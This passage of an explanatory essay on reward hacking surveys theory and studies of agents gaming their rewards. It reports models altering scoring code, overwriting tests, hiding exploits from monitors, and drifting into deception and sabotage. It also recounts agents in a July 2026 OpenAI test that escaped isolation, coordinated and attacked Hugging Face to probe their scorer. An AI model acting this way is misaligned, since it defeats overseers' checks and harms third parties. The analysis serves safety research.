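A classifier also learns only from samples. Suppose every training picture of a chicken shows a farmyard, and no other training picture does. Then "label it chicken if it shows a chicken" and "label it chicken if it shows a farmyard" give the same labels, so training on either rule's labels with the same seed produces the same classifier. The proof above still holds with labels in place of rewards, even though the gradient of cross-entropy can be computed exactly. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to image classifiers' reliance on such shortcuts.

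So this objection succeeds against the strongest reading of Hubinger's argument, because learning from samples leaves the objective ambiguous whether or not the reward is a black box. Agents are special in how much ambiguity remains and where it remains.

The score for a wrong guess rules out fewer answers than a label does, and the difference multiplies over many samples. For ten of the cat, chicken or dog pictures, ten labels leave one possible set of answers, while the scores for ten wrong guesses leave two possible animals per picture, or $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets.

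An agent's objective is ambiguous even in the situations it trained on, because each reward covers only the episode that took place. An agent may play the same level a thousand times without its training ever using the reward for the millions of other routes through it. In image classification, by contrast, the label for an image determines the loss for every answer the classifier could have given.

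An agent also chooses its own data. A classifier sees its training pictures whatever it has learned so far, but an agent that has learned to run right will rarely explore to the left. If two reward functions differ only in the reward they give for going left, training becomes less and less likely to distinguish them as the policy settles. Choosing its own data can also help the designer. An agent that wrongly expects a high reward somewhere tends to go there, and the reward it receives can correct that expectation, provided the reward itself is correct. A classifier has to wait for somebody to supply the right picture.

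### What would gradients add?

Pathwise gradients would sometimes distinguish two reward functions that give the same values at the sampled points. Suppose a cart stops at position 2. The rewards $-(x-3)^2$ and $-(x-1)^2$ both give −1, but the first has a slope of 2 there and the second has a slope of −2. One sample with a gradient is enough to tell which way the cart should move. With values alone, the training program would need a second sample.

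However, the gradient only describes the reward very close to the sample. Suppose the designer changed the reward so that it jumps to 100 for any position beyond 50. If the cart never went near 50 in training, the values and slopes there would stay the same, and so would the trained policy. The designer could rule out the jump by assuming that the reward is a simple quadratic, but that information would come from the assumption.

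Gradients wouldn't have helped in CoinRun either. Imagine a smooth version in which $R$ is minus the squared distance between the character and the coin, and $R'$ is minus the squared distance to the end of the level. With the coin at $c$ and the end at $e$, the slopes with respect to the character's position $x$ are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = -2(x-c), \qquad \frac{\partial R'}{\partial x} = -2(x-e)$$

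Since $c = e$ in every training level, these are equal, and the two runs are identical even with an exact gradient. The two reward functions respond differently to moving the coin, but the policy doesn't control the coin, so training never uses that derivative. Someone reading the two formulas would see the difference at once, which is why Hubinger asked whether training could use a known reward function other than by sampling it.

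### Do sparse rewards leave more room for surprises?

The ambiguity also depends on how often the agent receives a reward. The AI safety writer porby compared two ways of training a simulated two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. One gives a reward only at the top, while the other gives a reward at every step, designed to correct even a slightly misplaced toe. The frequent rewards largely determine how the robot must walk. The single reward leaves the robot free to reach the top in any way, including by exploiting an error in the physics simulation to fling itself across the map.

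Porby didn't conclude that sparse rewards are dangerous in practice, because without help the robot would never reach the top. Whatever provides that help, such as pretraining on human text or the rules of a game, also narrows the range of likely solutions. On this view, safety depends on how freely the optimiser can search for solutions, and one can infer little about that from the name "reinforcement learning".

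Steven Byrnes agreed about the two extremes but thought porby had underrated the cases in between. A system could have enough structure to learn well and still find solutions that its programmers never imagined. His example was MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and video games by building its own model of each. Someone who reads its source code can't tell which chess strategies it will use, only that they will probably win. He also thought that future methods might find their own intermediate goals on the way to a distant reward, so the difficulty of learning from sparse rewards would no longer offer much protection.

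Porby accepted that such systems are possible, and that versions of MuZero working in more open-ended settings would be more concerning. The remaining disagreement was mostly about emphasis, with porby stressing how far MuZero still is from an unguided search through all possible policies. Neither offered an experiment, and their examples don't measure how many solutions a given reward leaves open.

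Porby's point about constraint seems right, but a designer who rewards the wrong toe placements will train the robot to walk badly. A single reward at the summit doesn't specify how the robot should walk, and that may be the right objective for a designer who only cares about reaching the top and doesn't know the best way to walk.

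## Why does search for reward find behaviour the designer did not want?

A designer can read every line of a reward function and still not know which behaviour will earn the most reward. The highest-scoring behaviour also depends on the environment, and often the only practical way to find it is to run the search.

Trial and error doesn't make up for what the designer failed to foresee, because it selects on the score alone. An honest program and one that exploits a bug in the tests may tie on reward, but the tie usually doesn't last. Suppose a coding agent solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and exploits a bug in 6%, with a reward of 1 for either and 0 for anything else. The average reward is 0.08, so either kind of success beats it by 0.92, and the gradients for a softmax policy are

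$$\text{honest: } 0.02\times 0.92 = 0.018 \qquad\qquad \text{exploit: } 0.06\times 0.92 = 0.055$$

The exploit's logit rises three times as fast as the solution's, and its lead grows with every step. The exploit comes to dominate because the agent finds it more often, even though it earns no more reward than the solution. On a hard task, a bug may well be easier to find than a solution.

### The boat race

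OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the best-known example, from 2016. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The company assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly.

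DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, the same mistake as with the robot and the door. Anyone who had compared the points from circling with the points from racing could have predicted the result, but presumably nobody made the comparison because circling hadn't occurred to them.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that this won't happen. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the functions rank in opposite ways:

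$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the true return and $J_2$ is the proxy return, the two are hackable when switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises $J_2$ but lowers $J_1$. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room, because no choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on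 the true reward.

But this safety disappears if the robot can act at random, as most policies do in training. Suppose it cleans each room half the time. If it then cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1.

The same thing happens in general because a policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action there. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in the frequencies will raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that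 are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always a less trivial unhackable proxy, provided at least two of the policies behave differently.

The theorem counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small, so a hackable proxy may do little harm. A robot that maximises the proxy for the attic and the bedroom will clean both, so the owner gets at least 2 out of a possible 3. The definition also counts excellent behaviours that have a low proxy reward and that a search would never find. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand and saw hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

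*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts hacking only if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to clean each room half the time, its true return is 1.5. Optimising the proxy that omits the kitchen is not hacking, but optimising the proxy that rewards only the attic is hacking if the robot leaves the other rooms alone, because its true return is then 1.

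Both definitions depend only on the reward functions, the environment and the available policies, not on whether the optimiser has a gradient or the agent can see the proxy.

### Models that know what the designer wanted

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race. Modern language models can often infer what the user wants, so they might exploit fewer mistakes in the reward.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence against this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two sets of software and research tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on the first set, HCAST, and in about 30% of runs on the second, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, the model hacked the reward in every run. For example, it altered the scoring code or looked up an answer that the scoring program had already computed.

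METR suggests that RE-Bench had more reward hacking because the model could read the entire scoring function there, which would make it easier to exploit. METR adds that harder tasks or different surrounding software may also explain the difference.

The model could also identify its plans as cheating. After one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also varied the instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. The model planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended, and 70% when told that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers. With so few runs, the differences between these figures mean little, but the model still planned to hack in most runs with every version.

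The model earned no reward for its score in these tests, because it wasn't being trained. METR's explanation is that it had learned to cheat in training on similar tasks. That is plausible, but METR didn't observe the training.

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR's time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the time horizon estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considers none of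 the values reliable.

### Watching a model learn to cheat

Companies rarely let outsiders watch them train their largest models, so researchers study how reward hacking develops in smaller ones. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They deliberately gave the models permission to overwrite the tests, but never prompted them to do so.

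For about the first ten steps, many attempts overwrote the tests, though some of this may just have been a habit of adding tests to code. The new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own programs failed, so overwriting earned little reward. For the next 15 steps or so, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, usually without success. They then went back to overwriting the tests, this time with versions that any program would pass, and this behaviour soon dominated training. Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds.

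Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest work earned too little reward. With easier problems, the model that could solve more of them never returned to cheating, though the weaker one still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, in stages from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. We would expect this from the gradients at the start of this section, where the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours grows faster.

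The set-up made cheating unusually easy, and Wu and Tang say that companies don't normally configure coding systems this way. An engineer could simply make the test file read-only. But the experiment shows that a model that behaves honestly for a period in training may still hack again later.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, revisited the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. In several of these games, the agent receives a reward, while a hidden score measures what the researchers actually want. One of them, Boat Race, is a small circuit with arrow tiles. The agent earns reward for crossing an arrow in the right direction, but the hidden score measures progress around the track.

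| Model | What it did | Reward received | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, not trained on the game | Completed laps | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO | Stepped back and forth over one arrow | about 22 | about 0 |

Before training, the Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both measures, so the gap between the two scores came from training. Giving separate credit to each step didn't help in the two other games where Çağatan and Zhao tried it. In a game with a forbidden shortcut, prompting the models to explore more only delayed the problem. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models stick with the first rewarding behaviour they find and never try the alternative.

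That is probably part of the explanation, but the rewards in the table suggest another. The model that completed laps earned only 24, barely more than the ones that stepped back and forth, although Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible reward is about 50. Even if the trained models had tried a lap, they would have earned little extra reward for it.

### Does a wrong objective end in catastrophe?

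Most of these failures are harmless, and engineers can usually fix them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this won't last. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In one of their examples, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. This could cause a disastrous blackout.

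In one mathematical model, the designer chooses a proxy reward before finding out which outcomes are possible. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The result is a catastrophe if it is worse than some threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between two baselines. The first is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective and may rearrange the world into something terrible.

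The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$\text{bits} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;D\bigl(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is close to the value of maximising an unrelated objective, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome is at most $p$. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $v = 0.01$,

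$$D = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.3$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits. The factor of 1,000 is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The agent picks the possible outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so the ranking has to be good for about 1,000 different sets of possible outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome may take terabytes, and that the designer may need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But by their formula, $D$ depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a million is acceptable, picking one out takes about 20 bits, and picking out a billion takes 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. At one bit per comparison, that is still a lot of human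 feedback, but it is far less than a billion terabytes. Their figure would require acceptable outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare.

The theorem also assumes that the designer's reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. Learning that a blackout on Monday is bad wouldn't help the agent judge a blackout on Tuesday. The paper relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal rewards, and argues that the requirement stays just as large. But that argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If instead each outcome is possible independently with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a group contains 10,000 of them, at least one is possible more than 99.99% of the time, and the factor of 1,000 falls to about 1. The real factor is presumably somewhere in between, so the theorem doesn't establish how much feedback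 is enough.

Two other assumptions matter as much: that the proxy never changes, and that the agent maximises it perfectly. In reality, engineers usually correct a reward when they see it go wrong, and they stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also prove that for any limited amount of information, some proxy optimised to a suitably weak level does better than the useless but safe policy. But they don't show how to find that level in practice.

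Their argument implies that more capable agents should do more damage with the same faulty reward. The evidence on how often current models hack is mixed. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that two studies found more hacking in more capable models, each with one model family as an exception, while a third found less. Rogero also finds that the hacking methods have become more sophisticated.

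### Would any strong optimiser do the same?

The agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorem knows the proxy objective in full and still causes a catastrophe, because maximising the wrong objective is harmful however well the agent understands it. So the unwanted behaviour doesn't seem to come from hidden rewards or missing gradients.

The evidence mostly supports this objection, as the image generators trained with an exact gradient showed. Rogero adds an example from supervised learning, where a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. This example is weaker because the labels were correct but did not rule out a shortcut, as with the chickens in the farmyard.

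The method of search matters, and the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a deliberate loophole. With ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to 0 after two.

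They then limited the updates to directions in which the parameters had moved during brief supervised training on clean examples. With the same faulty reward, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. This is a preliminary study of one small model, and the clean examples provided extra information about what the designers wanted. But the result suggests that a faulty reward does less harm when the search is restricted.

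### Finding out too late

If the designer could work out the best policy in advance, they could correct the reward before training. They can sometimes do this for a problem as small as the robot and the door, but not for a coding agent, which could write too many different programs to check. If the reward is a neural network, they can't tell what it rewards by reading it. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a reward model to favour a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The company discovered this only after several of its models had started to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often.

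So the designer usually learns about a flaw after the agent has found it, and can't detect it from the reward alone. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, training would have looked successful to anyone who watched only the proxy, while the model's real ability fell to nothing. To detect the problem, the designer needs a second source of information, such as a hidden score, a person who reads the code, or another model that checks for cheating.

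These checks also miss some cases of hacking. METR compared two of them on the same set of runs from an earlier model. One looked for suspiciously high scores, and the other used a language model to read the transcripts. Together they found five cases of hacking, but only two of these turned up in both.

METR warns that penalising a known exploit in training can teach the model to hide it. Suppose a monitor catches an obvious exploit 95% of the time and a subtle one 5% of the time, and the reward is 0 for a run that it catches and 1 otherwise. The obvious exploit then earns 0.05 on average and the subtle one 0.95, so training favours the subtle one. METR thinks it is better to use the monitor to find the gap in the scoring code and then close it. But Marklund and colleagues point out that there may be too many gaps to close all of them in advance. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers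 blocked some of the commands their coding agents used to look up answers, the agents tried others.

When the designer discovers unwanted behaviour late, the harm depends on where the search takes place. With CoastRunners, OpenAI lost little more than a training run. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

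## Does a trained agent come to pursue a reward it was never shown?

A coding agent may cheat on its tests because training has strengthened particular tricks, such as returning the expected outputs. Or it may cheat because it is trying to get a high score and cheating looks like the easiest way. Both agents can earn the same reward in training. The difference may only matter when they get a chance to change the score itself. The second agent has a strong reason to take that chance, even if the first has learned no trick for it.

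The second agent is a reward-seeker. Training may seem unlikely to produce one, because most agents never observe their reward. In 2022, two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether an agent would come to pursue reward anyway.

### Why reward might only shape the agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce "reward optimisers", strictly defined as agents that reliably choose reward over other outcomes. If a robot could either put rubbish in a bin for no reward or leave it on the floor and get a reward, a reward optimiser would reliably leave it on the floor.

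Turner's argument starts with how the update works. A person trains the robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led to the action. Those computations were probably about the rubbish, the bin and the robot's arm, so the robot becomes more likely to pick up rubbish when it sees some. A press could also strengthen a thought like "this will get me a reward", but it doesn't create that thought, so the robot would have to have it first. Turner compares the reward to the blue walls of a room where the robot always works. We wouldn't expect the robot to start putting rubbish away to see blue walls.

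Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the update would strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would then put away less rubbish. A robot that judges plans by how much rubbish gets put away would therefore not press it. Turner thinks people likewise avoid some highly rewarding experiences because they foresee that those experiences would change what they care about.

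Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim for reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. The CoinRun agents, which ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin, fit this account. Turner also points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

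Turner allows several exceptions:

- *Value iteration* keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead there. If pressing the button is worth enough, the final policy will cross the world to press it. But this guarantee depends on covering every relevant state and action, and a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.
- AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, plans explicitly to maximise reward. Turner accepts that it would kill people and seize control of its reward, but he doesn't think trained systems resemble it.
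- A robot that bumps into the button early in training may learn to press it, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. One critic complained that this treats programs like AlphaZero, which plans its moves in chess and Go, as annoying exceptions. AlphaZero does search for moves that lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. But its search covers only moves on the board, so it can't discover a plan for changing the recorded result.

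Language models pose a more serious problem for Turner's argument. A robot that starts with random parameters has no concept of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about graders, reward functions and cheating before its first episode of reinforcement learning. From the start, it can reason about what the grader will check, and if this helps it score well, training will make it do so more often. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since withdrawn the argument that thoughts about reward would come too late, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimiser by his definition.

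### Why a capable agent might investigate its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with the process that provides its reward. In their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera and chooses actions to maximise it.

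All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it can't tell from experience which one its future rewards will match. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If it does, its reward will match the paper, and from then on it will try to make the camera see a 1.

This could be dangerous because the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk that meddling humans, asteroids or cosmic rays will damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth.

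The argument has six assumptions, each of which could fail:

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It may never ask where reward comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Designers may keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis | Its training may make that hypothesis much more complicated than the alternative |
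| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It may care only about the near future |
| Given enough possible actions, it can probably find a way to interfere | Designers may isolate it physically |
| It can beat less capable opponents, if winning is possible | It may never become capable enough |

Cohen accepts that the third assumption would not hold for some agents. For a program that has only seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that stores the results of simulated games. He expects this to change for agents that do useful work in the real world, because they already need a model of that world.

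We can use numbers to see how the second and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by doing what its designers want, and testing the camera would cost it five steps of work, or 3 points. It gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance of being right, in which case it could earn 1 per step afterwards. If it cares about the next $T$ steps, the expected gain from the test is

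$$0.1\times(1-0.6)\times(T-5) - 3$$

With $T = 50$ this is −1.2, so the test isn't worth it. With $T = 1{,}000$ it is 36.8 because the possible gain lasts longer, and the agent runs the test even though it thinks the camera hypothesis is probably wrong.

The argument depends on the agent having to infer what it is rewarded for from past rewards that fit more than one answer, as in CoinRun. If the designers could build the objective into the agent without relying on any observed signal, the agent would have nothing to test. The argument applies whether or not the reward has a gradient, and whatever method the agent learned by, as long as the agent has to work out where its reward comes from.

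### Where the two arguments conflict

The conflict is mostly over the first assumption. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne treat the agent as a planner that observes its reward and tries to get more of it. Turner's robot doesn't observe its reward and acts on whatever aims training has given it, so it may understand what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to notice what raises the score, form a theory about why, and use that theory in later attempts. Whatever its deeper reason for playing, it is deliberately optimising its reward. He thinks an agent that learned this strategy would also consider it in other settings and find that it worked.

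The first half of this answer is persuasive, because an agent that has to learn the rules from its score must pay attention to the score. The second half is much less certain, because an agent can work out the rules without valuing the score for its own sake. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives, so they aren't pure reinforcement learners and we can learn little about trained agents from their restraint.

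Both arguments could be right about different systems. Turner's fits a robot that has settled aims from training and never sees its score, while Cohen's fits an agent that must discover its objective during the task by watching a score. Current language-model agents have features of both, because they don't receive the reward as an input but can often run tests, read about how a benchmark works and make guesses about the grader.

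### Several motives, one training record

More recent work treats an agent's possible motives as competing explanations for the behaviour that training has selected. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, call this the *behavioural selection model*. They ask which patterns of thought affect training in ways that make those same patterns most likely to influence the agent's behaviour afterwards.

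Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of agent that training might produce. *Fitness-seekers* value being selected or something closely connected to it, such as reward. *Schemers* have some other long-term goal and do well in training to gain the power to pursue it later. *Kludges* have several narrower aims, such as making test cases pass and pleasing the user. If perfectly adapted to training, all three do whatever training rewards most, including exploiting the tests.

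Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) divides the first group further. One agent may want high reward for the whole episode, while another wants a high return for its current action only. If the only reward comes at the end, both aims lead to the same behaviour. A third agent may want to influence the model the company deploys, even if this means giving up reward now.

Mallen suggests distinguishing some of these with an "honest test". The developers put the agent in an isolated system, give it full control of its own training there, and tell it truthfully what they are doing. In the idealised cases, the agents would respond as follows:

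| Motive | Response to the test |
|---|---|
| Wants reward in this episode | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Wants influence after training | Refuses, since the developers might not deploy it |
| Has a long-term goal that needs such influence | Refuses for the same reason |
| Has a kludge of narrower aims | Hard to predict |

An agent that wanted to do its job would presumably refuse too, so only the first response is really informative. The test also works only if the agent believes it is honest. The agent may suspect that the developers will stop it as soon as it touches its reward and then train it not to. That training may produce an agent that has only learned to distrust such tests, or one that wants influence instead of reward and is harder to detect.

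Since all these motives fit the training record, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Mallen suggests that training may favour simple aims that apply in many tasks. "Get a high reward" is simpler in this sense than a long list of tricks. A schemer must also reason from its long-term goal to the reward, and this extra step may fade if it is never needed in training.

One commenter doubted that reward-seeking simplifies a policy much, because you can know that you should do well on a test without knowing how. A coding agent that seeks a high score still has to know how to write the program. Seeking reward replaces only the part of the policy that determines what to attempt, and that part may be small.

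Mallen also says the model leaves out how agents may change their aims by reflecting on them, which might be the main influence on their motives.

### When would thinking about reward pay?

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, turns part of this into a small mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. If the first kind has probability $p$ and average reward $S$, and the second has average reward $L$, the overall average is

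$$J = pS + (1-p)L$$

Training can raise this average by making the more successful kind of attempt more common, or by improving the model's skill at either kind. If $p$ and $L$ are each controlled by a logit, the gradients with respect to those logits are

$$p(1-p)(S-L) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

Suppose the model thinks about reward in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, starting at 1%. It earns 0.5 on average in those attempts and 0.1 in the others. The gradient is about 0.004 for the habit of thinking about reward and 0.089 for ordinary skill. If training follows both gradients at equal rates, ordinary skill improves much faster. By the time the model earns 0.5 without thinking about reward, $p$ has risen only to about 1.04%, and thinking about reward has almost no advantage left.

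Now suppose there are 100 such tasks, and that learning to think about reward in one carries over fully to the others, while the ordinary skills don't carry over at all. Each task then adds its 0.004 to the same habit, for a total of about 0.4, and $p$ passes 50% while ordinary skill still earns only about 0.13 per attempt. If ordinary skills carried over equally well, both gradients would grow together and the extra tasks wouldn't give reward-seeking this advantage.

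The post finds the same pattern in simulations with less uniform tasks. The rarer reasoning about reward is at first, the more varied training has to be before such reasoning dominates. But this follows from assuming that such reasoning helps early on and transfers at least as well as other skills. Nobody has measured these quantities in a large model, and the post proposes starting with small ones. It reports, though, that its author and colleagues had already seen such reasoning emerge in practice.

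Hiding the reward may give models an initial advantage from thinking about the grader. Such thinking adds little if the instructions describe everything the tests check, but if the instructions are vague, a model that guesses which cases the tests cover may score higher than one that only does what it was told. Designers who hide their tests to prevent cheating may therefore also be rewarding models for guessing what is in them.

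### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward hacking might broaden. A model might first learn a shortcut for one task, then a more general way to get high scores from imperfect graders, and perhaps eventually behave strategically towards whoever is evaluating it. According to the survey, recent work suggests this progression in some cases.

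Some of the best-known evidence for such broadening comes from a study Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic's team started from a pretrained model, told it about some ways of manipulating rewards, and went on to train it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat and also became more inclined to deception and sabotage, which are much more serious than exploiting a test.

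This is hard to explain if the model learned only a few coding tricks. It also doesn't show that the model had come to want reward, which wouldn't by itself explain sabotage that earns none. Another explanation is that a model trained to cheat comes to act like the sort of character who cheats, and who may also lie. The effect of the instructions supports this explanation. Strictly forbidding the cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, while telling the model in training that cheating was allowed reduced the spread. Such instructions change what the cheating means, but not which programs pass the tests.

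After further training on ordinary conversations, the model still misbehaved in some contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used supervised training to study how this can happen. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to write its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

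A second experiment trained the model on poisonous fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, and safe recipes for everything else. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

These models learned from fixed examples, so the results don't show how often reinforcement learning would have the same effect. When Dubiński and colleagues made the training more like reinforcement learning, by using the model's own answers or including its reasoning, the problem generally shrank but didn't disappear. Their results still make it harder to infer a model's motive from a few tests that find no problem, since those tests may all lack the cue that triggers it.

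An earlier Anthropic experiment provides some evidence for Turner's side too. Researchers trained Claude on increasingly serious ways to game its tasks, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. Turner takes this as support for his prediction, though a model could also hold back because it expected someone to notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

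In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine what had happened.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake. They wanted a general way to get a passing score anyway. The researchers judged that the attack was meant more to understand how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

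The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they didn't think they could use those answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any obtained in an unintended way. They had formed a detailed theory of how they were scored, and they put enormous effort into getting past this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

This looks a lot like what Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted, because the agents were uncertain about the source of their score and put a lot of effort into investigating it. It is also a bigger problem for Turner's view than ordinary reward hacking, because many of these agents were trying to tamper with the grading itself, whereas an agent that hard-codes the answers to a test still submits work to be graded.

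But several motives would explain it. The agents may have valued the score for its own sake. They may have learned in training to get past any obstacle to passing. Or they may have taken passing to be their assigned job and been far too willing to break rules to do it. Turner's definition can't settle the question because it requires a choice between finishing the task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task, and an agent with an impossible task can't finish it.

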